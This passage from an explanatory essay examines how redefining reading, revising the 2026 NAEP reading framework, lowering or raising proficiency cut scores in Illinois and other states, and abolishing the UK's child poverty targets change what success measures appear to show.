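People blamed teachers, schools, tests and pupils' backgrounds, and proposed a remedy for each. Kamhi thought some might help but doubted they could raise reading levels dramatically while high-stakes tests reflected the broad view. On the narrow view, dyslexia, a difficulty with recognising words, would be the only true reading disability. He offered the narrow definition as a provocation and wrote that he was not naive enough to expect anyone to adopt it.

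Hugh Catts, another researcher on reading disabilities, supported him in a companion article, and the two later wrote about the subject together in the magazine of the AFT, an American teachers' union. They argue that word recognition and comprehension are different kinds of ability. Children can learn to recognise words within a few years, largely through explicit teaching of phonics, and can then apply the skill to almost any text. Comprehension develops over a lifetime and varies with the topic, as it did for the weak readers who knew a lot about baseball.

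Catts and Kamhi think American schools have overlooked this difference. In 2000 the National Reading Panel, an expert group that Congress commissioned, reviewed the research on phonological awareness (hearing the separate sounds in words), phonics, fluency, vocabulary and comprehension. These became known as the five pillars of reading instruction, and laws in 34 states refer to them. Listing comprehension beside phonics suggests that teachers can teach it the same way, as a skill that pupils master once and use everywhere. Catts and Kamhi describe a principal who adopts a phonics-based curriculum and is shocked when third-grade scores on the state reading test hardly improve. The simple view predicts that result for a school full of pupils like Ana.

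They therefore want separate tests. Schools in the United Kingdom and Australia already give young children a phonics screening check, which includes made-up words such as "vap". A child can't have memorised these words, so she has to work out the sounds from the letters. A test like this would identify failing readers under the narrow definition, and Ben would be one of them. Whether the crisis would disappear depends on how many pupils resemble him, and we can't find that out by changing the definition.

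The main objection is that the comprehension problem would remain under another name. When the definition narrows, the number of failing pupils in the table drops from three to one, but Ana and Cara understand no more than before. A government that adopted the narrow view and stopped reporting comprehension could announce the end of the reading crisis without having taught pupils anything. Catts and Kamhi instead want schools to keep measuring comprehension under its own name. As long as schools do so, the narrow view helps teachers find the cause of a problem without hiding it.

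### Testing pupils on topics they have studied

Catts and Kamhi's later article is mostly about what to do for pupils like Ana. They recommend teaching comprehension through science, history and literature, so that pupils gain knowledge while they learn to understand texts. Many schools now use English lessons built around such topics, but these lessons often take time away from science and social studies. Catts and Kamhi would instead teach comprehension within those subjects, at least in the early grades, where one teacher usually teaches every subject. They cite the MORE trials in support and admit that the change would require new curricula and teacher training.

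Catts and Kamhi would also test reading with passages on topics that the school has taught, instead of unpredictable ones. A few districts in Louisiana have tried this with a humanities test that takes its texts and topics from the state's recommended curriculum. Pupils must show what they have learned and how well they can read and write about it. The pandemic interrupted the project, and few other districts joined because it covered only some grades.

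Such a test gives every pupil a chance to learn the background first, which matters most for children who don't pick it up at home. Teachers can also prepare pupils for it by teaching history instead of drilling them in question types. But a pupil may answer from memory of the lesson without understanding the passage, the problem Messick described with familiar texts. Using a new passage on a topic the class has studied would reduce this risk but not remove it.

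Catts and Kamhi then ask whether schools should be measuring comprehension at all. They suggest that today's high-stakes reading tests might be irrelevant if pupils could show what they had learned about science and history from their reading, and could write and talk about it well. This would change the construct again, from understanding a text to learning a subject. They don't expect this change soon, because states would need separate tests for many subjects, grades and curricula, as well as new state and federal rules.

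### Widening reading

#### The active view

In 2021 Nell Duke and Kelly Cartwright argued that the simple view leaves out too much. Some pupils struggle for reasons outside both parts of the formula. The two parts also overlap, since vocabulary and knowledge of word parts such as "un-" and "-ful" help readers both recognise and understand words. And readers have to manage their own reading, which takes motivation, strategies and executive function, the mental skills for planning and staying focused on a task. Duke and Cartwright called their alternative the active view of reading.

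Tunmer and Wesley Hoover, another long-standing defender of the simple view, replied in a published rebuttal that the simple view had never treated its two parts as unrelated or denied that other things matter. In the simple view, influences such as motivation affect reading comprehension through word recognition and language comprehension. They also objected that the active view lists many influences without specifying how they combine, which makes it harder to test.

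Suppose a pupil scores 0.9 on both parts of the formula, which predicts 0.81 for reading comprehension, but scores only 0.5. If researchers found many such pupils, and lessons in planning and checking raised their comprehension without changing either part, the active view would explain the results better. If careful testing usually found a hidden weakness in one of the two parts, the simple view would hold.

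The active view changes the explanation for pupils' reading difficulties more than it changes which pupils are counted as failing. An ordinary comprehension test would still identify the pupils in difficulty, and measures of motivation or attention could then help a teacher find the cause. Additional pupils would be counted as failing only if those measures became part of the definition of reading. A child who understood everything but disliked books could then count as a poor reader.

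#### Critical and applied reading

Under a wider definition from Lesley University in Massachusetts, a proficient reader should also be able to read critically and apply what she has read. A test based on it could ask pupils to judge whether an author has given enough evidence for a claim, or to use several short texts to argue for or against building bicycle lanes. This would change who fails, as Dev might understand every text and still do badly.

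Part of this definition is already in use. NAEP has included questions that require pupils to critique and evaluate texts since 2009. Tests of applied reading are harder to interpret, because a pupil who has to write an argument must write well as well as read well. Graders can ignore spelling and grammar, but organising an argument is also a writing skill. To show that the wider definition adds something, test results would have to include a fair number of pupils who answer ordinary questions about a text correctly but fail the critical or applied ones. If pupils rank in the same order on both kinds of question, the new questions mostly make the test harder.

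### The dispute over NAEP's 2026 reading framework

The question of what counts as reading became a public fight when NAEP revised its reading framework, which sets out what the test covers. In March 2019 the governing board voted unanimously to update the existing framework from 2004, partly because pupils now took the test on screens. A panel of educators and researchers recommended that the update "expand the construct of reading", and a smaller group of its members, chaired by P. David Pearson of the University of California, Berkeley, wrote the drafts.

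The 2004 framework defined reading as understanding written text, developing and interpreting its meaning, and using that meaning to suit the text, purpose and situation. The February 2021 draft, published as the National Assessment Governing Board's *Reading Framework for the 2026 National Assessment of Educational Progress* (2021), described comprehension as a cognitive process shaped by pupils' social and cultural experiences. On this sociocultural account, understanding still happens in a reader's head, but what she has learned at home, at school and in her community affects how she understands a text. Pearson's group gave the example of American teenagers who have to rely on what they know of other sports when they read about cricket in India.

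The draft would have affected scores through its "universal design elements", aids that every pupil can use, rather than through the new definition itself. Most of these aids, such as a highlighter or clearer directions, caused little dispute. The disputed ones supplied background knowledge through short introductions, pictures, videos and pop-up definitions.

One sample passage was a story about Hana, a girl learning the violin for a talent show. The drafters proposed a 30-second video of children playing stringed instruments and a pop-up box explaining "talent show". One question asks why Hana's brothers flee the house every day, and the clues are that they cover their ears and complain about the noise. The drafters wanted to test that inference, and they thought pupils who had never heard of a talent show should not be at a disadvantage. The example is weak because a child could probably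 answer the question without the definition.

The drafters also listed the kinds of knowledge that the test should and should not measure.

| Should affect the score | Should not affect the score |
|---|---|
| How writers organise texts, for example by cause and effect | Knowledge of the passage's topic |
| Vocabulary and sentence structures common in texts for that grade | Technical terms and idioms |
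| Genres and authors' techniques | Knowledge of school subjects such as science |

#### The case for the aids

Gina Cervetti, a literacy researcher at the University of Michigan who helped write the drafts, told Education Week that the aids would make NAEP a truer test of comprehension, because the results would depend more on how well pupils analysed a text and less on what they already knew (Schwartz, 2021, *‘Nation’s Report Card’ Has a New Reading Framework*). Critics saw the aids as an attempt to inflate the scores of groups that had traditionally done badly, which Cervetti firmly denied. She also thought the aids made the test more realistic, because people who meet an unfamiliar word outside an exam can look it up or ask someone.

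Pearson told Schwartz that the two sides disagreed about what real reading is, and that the answer depends on what kind of reading "we want to draw inferences about".

The drafters could also point to common practice. The National Assessment Governing Board's *Status Report and Next Steps for NAEP Reading Framework update* (2021), a briefing for its May 2021 meeting, includes a poll of state testing programmes. Of the 21 states that replied, none explicitly included background knowledge in its definition of reading comprehension. All 21 defined unfamiliar terms for pupils, and 17 of the 20 that answered a further question introduced passages with general information. In 2019, 8 of NAEP's own 35 sets of passages and questions had written introductions, and 3 had pop-up notes. The framework's technical advisers unanimously supported leaving topic knowledge out of what the test measures.

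#### The case against

E. D. Hirsch, whose 1987 book *Cultural Literacy* argued that schools should teach a shared body of knowledge, wrote an open letter asking the board to reject the draft. In *Major Changes Coming to the NAEP Reading Assessment*, Loveless quotes his main objection, that scores would become a worse guide to how well pupils read in the real world. A reader with little general knowledge will struggle with newspapers and books, and Hirsch wanted the test to reveal that.

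David Steiner, an education professor at Johns Hopkins University, used the word "yacht" to make a similar point. Some state tests avoid it because poorer children are less likely to have come across yachts. But adults meet the word in newspapers and novels, and Steiner thought it reasonable to expect schools to teach it. A test that explains or omits such words can't identify the pupils who will have trouble with them later.

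Chester Finn, a former chair of the board, feared that the aids would produce misleadingly cheerful results and hide problems that educators should confront. NAEP's scoring method addresses part of this worry. Its statisticians estimate each question's difficulty and adjust scores for it, so easier questions shouldn't raise the average by themselves. But the method assumes that all the questions measure the same thing. If the aids mainly help pupils who lack background knowledge, those pupils' scores will rise relative to the rest, and the results will show less of the gap in knowledge.

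Grover Whitehurst, a board member who had run the federal government's education research institute, objected to the theory as well as the aids. He thought the draft put too much weight on social and cultural influences and too little on mental processes. He also accused its authors of trying to define background knowledge "out of existence as a factor in reading comprehension".

#### An experiment that didn't settle it

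Neither side had good evidence about how the knowledge aids affect scores. The closest thing to it was a 2018 experiment, which the National Assessment Governing Board described in its May briefing. About 3,000 pupils answered the same questions on the same passages, either in NAEP's ordinary format or within a scenario that gave them a purpose for reading and guided them through the task. Pupils did better with the scenario on four of the six sets of questions, by 2 to 8 percentage points and 5 on average.

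The advantage was similar for boys and girls, for different racial and income groups, and for pupils with disabilities or limited English. This result reveals almost nothing about whether the aids in dispute narrow gaps between groups or inflate weaker groups' scores, because the experiment compared whole formats, and both could include introductions and pop-up notes. Income and race are also rough stand-ins for what a child knows about a topic. The National Center for Education Statistics, which runs NAEP, told the board that it had never measured pupils' background knowledge to find out whether those who knew less gained more from the aids.

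#### The compromise

By April 2021 the drafters had dropped the picture, audio and video introductions and suggested studying multimedia introductions separately. In May the board agreed on nine of the framework's eleven main parts, but not on the definition of reading or the aids. Whitehurst then rewrote the document himself, removing most references to sociocultural theory and reducing the role of the knowledge aids. His changes alarmed many of the original authors.

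The board's chair, former Mississippi governor Haley Barbour, set up a working group of eight board members, including Whitehurst, to find wording that everyone could accept. The full board approved the result unanimously on 5 August 2021, according to the National Assessment Governing Board's *Governing Board Approves Reading Framework*.

| | Draft of February 2021 | Version put to the vote |
|---|---|---|
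| Reading comprehension | A cognitive process shaped by social and cultural experiences | A process shaped by many factors, including the reader's own abilities |
| Name of the disputed aids | Knowledge-based | Informational |
| Introductions to a topic | Text, video or photographs | Brief text only |
| Pop-up definitions | Words or phrases pupils may not know | Obscure words or phrases that the question isn't testing |

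The limit on pop-ups partly answers Steiner's objection. It would be hard to call "yacht" obscure, and "talent show" probably wouldn't qualify either. But somebody still has to decide which words count as obscure, and Loveless points out that the compromise depends on how the contractors who write the questions interpret it.

The National Assessment Governing Board's *NAEP Reading Assessment Framework* (2021), the text put to the vote, still lists knowledge among the resources readers use, along with language, motivation and basic reading skills. It describes the role of knowledge in comprehension as "not controversial". The working group had decided how much help pupils would get, but not whether a lack of knowledge should count against them.

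Pearson called the final version something to celebrate but complained that a small group had overruled most of the people who wrote it. He said that requiring consensus was another name for minority rule. Whitehurst replied that many researchers and teachers shared his view of reading and that the drafting panel had included too few of them. Sixteen people who had worked on the drafts, including Pearson and Cervetti, later published their own account in *Advances and Missed Opportunities in the Development of the 2026 NAEP Reading Framework* (Forzani, Afflerbach and colleagues, 2022).

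#### What changed in 2026

The National Center for Education Statistics' *NAEP Communications and Recruitment Materials* (2025) give January to March 2026 as the dates for the first tests under the new framework. The main changes were:

- **Types of reading.** Separate results for reading in literature, science and social studies replaced the old division between literary and informational texts.
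- **Applied reading.** Pupils had to use what they had read, for example to solve a problem or write a blog post that drew on several opinion pieces. This brought NAEP closer to the wider definition of proficiency from Lesley University.
- **Groups of pupils.** The new reports separate richer and poorer pupils within each racial group where possible, and show former English learners as a group of their own.
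- **Data on how pupils work.** The framework expanded the use of computer records, such as how long pupils spend on a question and how often they look back at the text.

Despite the argument over the test, it changed relatively little. Under the 2021 plan, 16 of the 20 sets of passages and questions on the fourth-grade test would come from the 2024 test, as would 20 of the 24 sets for eighth grade. The board wanted this overlap largely to protect NAEP's trend line, but the overlap also limited how much any new definition of reading could affect the results.

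### Is background knowledge part of reading?

Hirsch and Cervetti agree that knowledge helps people understand what they read, but disagree about whether a pupil who lacks it should get a lower score. In Messick's terms, Cervetti treats topic knowledge as irrelevant to the construct, so letting it affect scores contaminates them. Hirsch treats it as part of the construct, so a test that supplies it leaves part of the construct unmeasured.

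The simple view gives Hirsch some support. A child who knows nothing about cricket will be as lost when someone reads the article aloud as when she reads it herself, so her problem is with language comprehension. But the formula describes how people understand texts, which doesn't determine what a particular test should be for.

Suppose two pupils are equally good at drawing inferences. One knows about sailing and gets 8 out of 10 on a passage about a yacht race, while the other doesn't and gets 5. With an introduction and a few definitions, both get 8. The second pupil's 8 better reflects how well he reasons about a text, but his 5 better predicts how he would cope with a newspaper article about sailing, unless he would look up the words, as Cervetti expects. Researchers could check whether pupils do this by testing them with and without the extra help, then watching them read unfamiliar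 articles with a phone or dictionary available. If they rarely looked anything up, Hirsch's prediction would probably be right.

It also matters whether the missing knowledge is about one topic or many. Whether a child knows about sailing is mostly luck, and a test with passages on many topics evens that out. Of the 21 states in the poll, 19 choose a wide range of topics for this reason. A child who knows little about most topics will still do badly on a varied test and will have the same trouble with most of what she reads outside school. Broad knowledge is therefore a better candidate for part of the construct than knowledge of any one topic.

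The fairness argument for the aids is weaker in NAEP's case because NAEP doesn't report individual scores. Each pupil sees only two sets of questions, so an unlucky topic could badly distort one pupil's score, but most of that luck averages out across thousands of pupils and 20 or more sets of questions. Any general difference in knowledge between groups remains. Hirsch wants the results to show that difference, while Cervetti wants to keep it separate from reading.

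NAEP can't use Catts and Kamhi's solution of testing pupils on topics they have studied. The United States has no national curriculum for the test to match, and federal law forbids using NAEP to influence what states teach.

The drafters answered that other tests should measure subject knowledge. That would work if pupils took those tests, but in 2026 NAEP tested history and civics only in eighth grade. So if the aids had removed the effect of background knowledge from the fourth-grade reading test, no other NAEP test that year would have measured how much fourth-graders knew about history or civics.

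NAEP already gives different questions to different pupils, so it could measure the effect of the knowledge aids directly by giving the same passages to two random groups, one with the aids and one without. If it also asked pupils what they knew about each topic, the results would show how much a lack of knowledge lowers scores and for whom. NAEP could then publish how well pupils understand a text both with and without the aids.

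## Lowering, raising or renaming the pass mark

In 2025 Illinois lowered the minimum score for "proficient" and reported many more proficient readers. Lowering the mark isn't necessarily dishonest, because the old one may have been too high. No measurement can show where the mark belongs, so somebody has to decide how well someone must read to pass.

### How a panel sets a cut score

States usually ask teachers to recommend a cut score and officials to approve it. The Illinois State Board of Education's *Standard Setting Report* (2025) describes the process from start to finish.

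More than 100 educators first wrote descriptions of what pupils know and can do at each of four levels, from Below Proficient to Above Proficient. In July 2025, 147 teachers met for a week in panels, one for each grade and subject. Panel members took the test, then pictured a borderline pupil, one who only just fits the description of "proficient". For each question, they decided whether such a pupil would have at least an even chance of getting it right. For essays, they chose the score the pupil would most likely get. Each member's cut score is the sum of these judgements, and the panel recommends the median. This is a version of the Angoff method, the best-known way of setting cut scores.

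Picturing a borderline pupil is hard. On the 75-question ACT English test, which Illinois gives in grade 11, one panel member's first judgements put "proficient" at 31 correct answers and another's at 74. Panels therefore vote several times, with more information each time. Before the second vote in grades 3 to 8, members saw how real pupils at different scores had answered. Before the third, they saw what share of the state's pupils would reach each level. A smaller group from all the panels then compared the grades, using a spreadsheet that showed how any change would affect pass rates. The state board approved the result without changes.

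The old mark for "proficient" in English was 750 in every grade. The panels for grades 4, 6 and 8, which met first, started with marks far above that.

| Grade | First vote | Second vote | Third vote | After the cross-grade review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 779 | 754 | 752 | 737 |
| 6 | 779 | 736 | 739 | 741 |
| 8 | 786 | 769 | 758 | 745 |

ISBE thinks the first votes were high because newcomers tend to expect too much of borderline pupils' essays. But the panels' final English recommendations for grades 3 to 8 averaged 748, almost the same as the old mark of 750. The cross-grade review lowered the average to 740, so it accounts for about 8 of the 10 points by which the English mark fell. In mathematics, the panels themselves lowered the mark from 750 to an average of 742, and the review took off only about one more point.

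The review had a legitimate purpose. Separate panels can set uneven marks, so that a child who learns steadily is proficient in one grade and not in the next. The adopted English marks avoid this by rising two points a grade, from 735 in third grade to 745 in eighth, but marks rising from 745 to 755 would have avoided it equally well. The reviewers had to stay within the range of the panels' final votes, and they looked at the resulting pass rates while choosing how high to set the marks within it.

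### The case for a lower bar in Illinois

The state superintendent, Tony Sanders, gave the expected effect on pass rates in a presentation (Sanders, in *Right-Sizing Illinois’ Proficiency Benchmarks*).

| Subject | 2024, old cut scores | 2025, new cut scores (preliminary) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 41% | 53% |
| Mathematics | 28% | 38% |
| Science | 53% | 45% |

Sanders argued that the English and mathematics marks had been among the strictest in the country and had labelled capable students "not proficient". These labels affect which courses students take, because Illinois high schools must automatically place those who score Above Proficient in the next advanced course. ISBE's *Illinois Right-Sizes Assessment Performance Levels* (2025) reports that the state teachers' union and the principals' association both backed the change. The state also raised the science mark, which it considered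 too low, and this counts against the suspicion that officials only wanted better-looking results.

Sanders's main evidence of mislabelling was weaker. He described three graduates who had missed the old mark and gone on to college, including one with a 3.9 grade average and seven advanced courses. Any pass mark will fail some people who later do well and pass some who don't. Judging the mark requires knowing how common each error is, and three chosen examples can't show that.

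In the college data that the panels used, a student who just reaches the new ACT mathematics mark of 19 has an estimated 63 per cent chance of earning at least a C in College Algebra, so more than a third of such students would fall short. Eastern Illinois University, one of the state's own examples, asks for a 20 to enter that course.

ISBE's *Right-Sizing Illinois’ Benchmarks for Proficiency* (2025), a set of answers for parents and schools, states that the old benchmarks took no account of data on college and career expectations. ISBE's own *Illinois Assessment of Readiness (IAR) Technical Report 2024–2025* (2025) contradicts this. According to the report, the states that designed the original test defined readiness as at least a 75 per cent chance of a C or better in college courses, and commissioned a study comparing their standards with the SAT, the ACT and NAEP.

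A 75 per cent chance of success in College Algebra corresponds to an ACT score of 23. In 2025, 26 per cent of Illinois eleventh-graders scored that high, while 39 per cent reached 19. In 2024, 26 per cent also passed under the old eleventh-grade mark, which was set on the SAT, according to Illinois Policy Institute's *Illinois lowers standards making more students seem “proficient”*. The old mathematics standard may therefore have been close to what its designers intended. A state can reasonably decide that a 63 per cent chance is good enough, but in doing so it changes its policy rather than correcting an error.

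The Illinois Policy Institute, which campaigns against many of the state's policies, accused officials of lowering standards to hide a crisis. Robin Steans, who leads the policy group Advance Illinois, told Chalkbeat (*More Illinois students are proficient, new test scores show*, 2025) that the state probably did need to review its cut scores, but she objected that it had not published results under the old and new scores side by side. The change also affects school ratings, because schools earn points based on how close they come to a target pass rate, and the state kept its 2025 targets unchanged while counting more pupils as proficient.

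### How far the bar moved

A bell curve gives a good estimate of how far a cut score has moved, based on the percentages of pupils who reach it before and after the change. If 41 per cent of pupils reach the cut score, it lies 0.228 standard deviations above the average. If 53 per cent reach it, it lies 0.075 below. Raising the share from 41 to 53 per cent by changing only the cut score therefore means lowering it by 0.228 + 0.075, or about 0.30 standard deviations.

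Higher scores account for a small part of the Illinois rise, less than one point of the 12. Sanders told Chalkbeat in October 2025 that the pass rate would have gone up under the old cut scores too, but that the state couldn't say by how much. The technical report, dated 1 December, contains the counts needed to work it out. In grades 3 to 8, 328,895 of the 787,600 pupils who took the English test (41.8 per cent) scored at least 750, the old pass mark. The new pass mark is about 0.28 standard deviations lower.

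Illinois's pass mark fell most in third grade, by 0.37 standard deviations. In that grade, 31.9 per cent of pupils reached the old mark and 46.1 per cent reached the new one. The testing organisation NWEA found that third-grade reading across the United States in 2025 was 0.14 standard deviations below its 2019 level. A loss of that size would lower a pass rate of 37 per cent to about 32. Lowering the pass mark as Illinois did would then raise the rate to 46 per cent, so a state whose third-graders had got worse at reading could report a gain of 9 points.

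ISBE advised parents not to compare the new pass rates with earlier ones and to use "student growth percentiles" instead. These rank each pupil's progress against that of pupils who had the same score a year earlier. They can show that one school is improving faster than another, but not whether pupils in Illinois as a whole are reading better, because the state average is always the 50th percentile.

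### Why gaps between groups change

Moving the pass mark can widen or narrow the gap in pass rates between two groups even if neither group's knowledge changes. Suppose both groups have bell-shaped score distributions with the same spread, and their averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart.

| Position of the cut score | Higher group passing | Lower group passing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation above the midpoint of the two averages | 27% | 8% | 19 points |
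| At the midpoint | 66% | 34% | 31 points |
| 1 standard deviation below the midpoint | 92% | 73% | 19 points |

The gap in pass rates is widest when the cut score falls between the two averages, where many pupils in the lower group just miss it and many in the higher group just pass. A very hard or very easy standard makes the groups look more alike by this measure. The ratio of pass rates follows a different pattern. At the highest cut score, the higher group passes more than three times as often as the lower one, and at the lowest only 1.3 times as often.

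Chicago's results show how a new cut score can change the gap between two pass rates. In 2024, about 18 per cent of the city's pupils in grades 3 to 8 were proficient in mathematics, compared with 28 per cent across Illinois. In 2025, under the new cut scores, the figures were 26.2 and 38 per cent, so the gap grew from 10 points to about 12. The 2024 figures imply that Chicago's scores were about 0.33 standard deviations below the state's. If that difference had stayed the same when the cut score moved, Chicago's new pass rate would have been 26.2 per cent, as the district reported. The exact match is partly luck because the figures are rounded, but nothing in them suggests that Chicago's pupils fell further behind. Average scores avoid this problem because they don't depend on the cut score.

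### Changes in other states

Illinois announced its change and defended it publicly. Oklahoma's education department released its 2024 results without mentioning that it had lowered its standards, according to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*. The share of fourth-graders proficient in reading appeared to have risen 24 points since 2022. Internal documents later obtained by the news site Oklahoma Voice showed that, under the old standards, overall results would have been about the same as the year before. *State's Academic Progress Stagnant* points out that the change also undid a 2017 reform that had raised Oklahoma's expectations to bring them closer to NAEP's.

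New York raised its pass mark in 2013, when it introduced harder tests and higher cut scores tied to the Common Core, a set of standards that most states had adopted. The pass rate in English for grades 3 to 8 fell from 55 to 31 per cent in one year. Officials said the new standard reflected readiness for college, while many parents and teachers objected that schools had not had time to teach the new material. The fall doesn't mean that children had become worse readers, and it doesn't measure how far the pass mark rose, because the test changed too.

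Kansas and Illinois both set new cut scores in 2025, and both had started with some of the country's higher standards in eighth-grade reading. Virginia started with one of the lowest and decided to raise it. If states with strict standards lower them and states with lenient ones raise them, the meaning of "proficient" will vary less from state to state. Researchers need a common scale to find out whether this is happening.

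### Placing state standards on the NAEP scale

The federal government compares state standards by matching percentages. *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales* (Yee and Cramer, 2026) gives the example of a state where 70 per cent of pupils are proficient on the state's own test. On NAEP, the top 70 per cent of pupils in the same state score 241 or more, so the state's standard corresponds to a NAEP score of 241. Researchers can do this without giving the same children both tests.

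In fourth-grade reading, NAEP Basic begins at 208 and NAEP Proficient at 238. Among the 48 states with data for every year that Yee and Cramer compared (they count the District of Columbia as a state), 26 had a standard below NAEP Basic in 2013, but only two did in 2022. The gap between the highest and lowest standards shrank from 76 points to 49. That is still wider than the 30 points between NAEP Basic and NAEP Proficient, so a child rated proficient in one state could, with the same reading ability, fall well short in another.

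NCES, the federal agency that runs NAEP, has released preliminary results for 2024. Of 51 fourth-grade reading standards, 46 fell within NAEP Basic, two within NAEP Proficient (Massachusetts and Rhode Island) and three below Basic (Iowa, Maine and Virginia). These results rely on a simplified method, and some states' placements may change in the final report.

#### What the mapping can't tell

Andrew Ho, an educational testing specialist at Harvard, has objected that the mapping misleads when the two tests measure different things. Matching percentages produces an answer whatever the tests contain. If 70 per cent of a state's children could swim a length of a pool, the same method would place "can swim" at 241 on the NAEP reading scale. State reading tests are much closer to NAEP than a swimming test is, but Illinois, for example, includes essay writing in its English score.

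Differences between the tests cause the most trouble when researchers follow a standard over time. In Kentucky in the early 1990s, fourth-grade reading scores rose steeply on the state test but not on NAEP. A fixed Kentucky cut score, mapped onto the NAEP scale before and after that rise, would have seemed to fall by about 0.8 standard deviations. A state can appear to have lowered its standard when its pupils have only improved on its own test.

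Something like this may have happened in Illinois. Its fourth- and eighth-grade reading standards were at the NAEP Proficient level in 2022 but only at NAEP Basic in the preliminary 2024 results, a year before the state lowered its cut scores. The state's own pass rates had been rising, while its NAEP results had held steady. The change of method could also explain the drop. The full study counts a standard slightly below the Proficient line as NAEP Proficient if its margin of error reaches the line, but the preliminary results don't include margins of error.

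Illinois officials argued that their bar was too high, relying on the 2022 mapping, which did show that most states had lower bars that year. But Yee and Cramer warn that the study doesn't measure the quality of a state's standards, and that what suits NAEP may not suit a particular state. Being stricter than other states is not in itself a reason to change the bar.

#### The "honesty gap"

Campaigners for higher standards use "honesty gap" to mean the difference between the share of pupils a state calls proficient and the share who reach NAEP Proficient. In Illinois, 30 per cent of fourth-graders reached NAEP Proficient in reading in 2024. On the state's 2025 test, about 50 per cent were proficient under the new cut score, while about 38 per cent would have been proficient under the old one. The new cut score widened the gap from about 8 points to about 20.

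Whether such a gap is dishonest depends on what the state tells people. Illinois defines a proficient pupil as one who is on track for their grade, while NAEP Proficient is a more demanding standard, so the two percentages should differ. A state could close the gap by adopting an unreasonably high cut score. The charge of dishonesty is more convincing against a state like Virginia, whose bar was below NAEP Basic, because the state could tell parents that a child was proficient when NAEP would have placed the child in its lowest group. The charge is strongest where a state hides a change, as Oklahoma did.

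### Does "proficient" mean grade level?

People also misread the word "proficient" on NAEP. NCES describes pupils at NAEP Proficient as showing competence in "challenging subject matter" and states that the level does not represent grade-level proficiency. But about two-thirds of American fourth-graders score below it, and people often conclude that these pupils can't read at grade level. By law the levels still have trial status more than 30 years after their introduction, and NCES advises people to interpret them with caution.

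Reinking and Smagorinsky (2026), two retired professors of literacy education, blame the levels themselves in a newspaper article. They object that officials introduced the levels under political pressure, against the advice of testing experts, and drew the lines by subjective judgement. As an illustration, they suggest renaming the four levels "below average", "average", "above average" and "far above average". About 60 per cent of pupils would then be average or better and, they write, "much of the reading crisis disappears".

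They are right that the usual headline is false. A pupil at NAEP Basic may well be reading at the level expected for their grade, and a clearer name would make it harder to claim otherwise. Judgement plays a large part in setting the cut-offs, as the votes in Illinois showed. The labels therefore need careful handling, but this is no reason to think the scores themselves are unreliable.

The suggested names would create a new problem, because "average" describes how a pupil compares with others, while the NAEP levels are fixed points on a scale. Some pupils just above 208 already score below the national average. If NCES kept the line at 208 and every child's reading improved greatly, pupils just above it would be called average despite being nearly at the bottom. If NCES moved the line to follow the average, the share of "below average" readers would stay much the same however well or badly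 children read.

Reinking and Smagorinsky have a better argument that doesn't depend on names. They point out that NAEP reading scores have changed relatively little since 1992, which makes it hard to describe low scores as a sudden collapse. But K-12 Dive reports that average reading scores in 2024 were 5 points lower than in 2019 in both fourth and eighth grade. In fourth grade that is about 0.13 standard deviations, close to NWEA's estimate for third-graders. This decline is in the scores themselves, so renaming "proficient" would not remove it.

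Renaming also does not help the roughly 40 per cent of fourth-graders who score below 208. "Below average" might make their scores sound more normal than "below Basic" does, since some pupils score below average on almost any test.

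## Missed targets replaced in public policy and medical trials

Governments and medical researchers sometimes replace a target they have missed or can see they will miss. They nearly always say they are correcting a poor measure, and sometimes they are right. If they put the original target in writing, outsiders can check that claim against the record.

### Child poverty in the UK

The *Child Poverty Act 2010*, which all the main parties supported, required the British government to meet four targets by the financial year 2020–21. Three appear below, with the latest figures from the Department for Work and Pensions' official statistics, *Households Below Average Income* (2026). The fourth covered children who had been poor in at least three of the last four years. The median is the middle household's income.

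| Measure | Which children count | Target for 2020–21 | Figure for 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative low income | Household income below 60% of that year's median | Under 10% | 21% |
| Low income and material deprivation | Household income below 70% of the median, and going without everyday goods | Under 5% | 14% |
| Absolute low income | Household income below 60% of the 2010–11 median, adjusted for inflation | Under 5% | No comparable figure |

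The Act also set an earlier target of no more than 1.7 million children in relative poverty in 2010–11. The actual number was 2.3 million, and according to *Child poverty target missed*, the government immediately announced plans to change the measure. By 2015 the country also seemed very unlikely to meet the later targets. *Child poverty*, a UK Parliament briefing for MPs, cites projections that it would miss them "under any plausible scenario", with relative poverty at more than twice its target.

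In July 2015 Iain Duncan Smith, the minister responsible, told Parliament that he would abolish the targets. The *Welfare Reform and Work Act 2016* replaced them with a duty to report how many children in England live in households where nobody works and how well pupils there do at school by age 16. This changed the construct. The Act also set no level that either measure had to reach, so the government could no longer miss a target.

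#### Income as a symptom

Duncan Smith argued that low income was a symptom of poverty, while worklessness and poor schooling were among its causes. In the debate, he said that the targets had led governments to spend heavily on moving families from just below an income line to just above it, without changing their lives (Parallel Parliament, 2015).

He also objected that the relative measure could move the wrong way. If the median income is £500 a week, the poverty line is £300, and a family on £295 counts as poor. If a recession cuts the median to £480, the line drops to £288 and the same family no longer counts as poor, although its income has not changed. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) found that something like this happened in 2010–11, when relative child poverty fell without poor families becoming better off.

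The flaw is real, but it doesn't affect the absolute measure, whose line moves only with prices. The government abolished that target too, so its reason applied to only part of the change. Checking whether the reason for a change applies to everything that was changed is useful in other fields as well.

A 2007 report had already made the same point as Duncan Smith, and his party had called the measures "poor proxies" when it supported the Act in 2010, so he hadn't invented his objection to excuse a failure. But the IFS had noticed another problem in 2012. The previous government had cut child poverty largely through benefits and tax credits, and by 2010–11 it was spending about £18 billion a year more on them for families with children than routine annual increases would have required. The new government ruled out further large increases but kept the targets, and dropping them later ended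 that contradiction without making any family better off.

#### The critics' reply

The government had consulted on new child poverty measures in 2012–13. In *Plans to axe child poverty measures have no support among experts*, Roberts and Stewart analysed 230 of the 257 responses, which they obtained through a freedom of information request. Of the 203 respondents who discussed income, only one wanted to leave it out of the measure, and only about 14 per cent of all respondents wanted to change the existing measures. Respondents were mostly councils, charities and academics who had chosen to reply, so the results are evidence of what people in the field thought, but not proof that they were right.

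Their better argument was that worklessness and poverty affect different groups of children. Most children below the poverty line had at least one working parent. Duncan Smith's own figures support the point. He told Parliament that 74 per cent of poor workless families who found work escaped poverty, so the other 26 per cent would have improved the new measure while remaining poor. A replacement measure that can improve while the original problem stays the same can't show whether that problem has been solved.

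#### The duty to keep publishing

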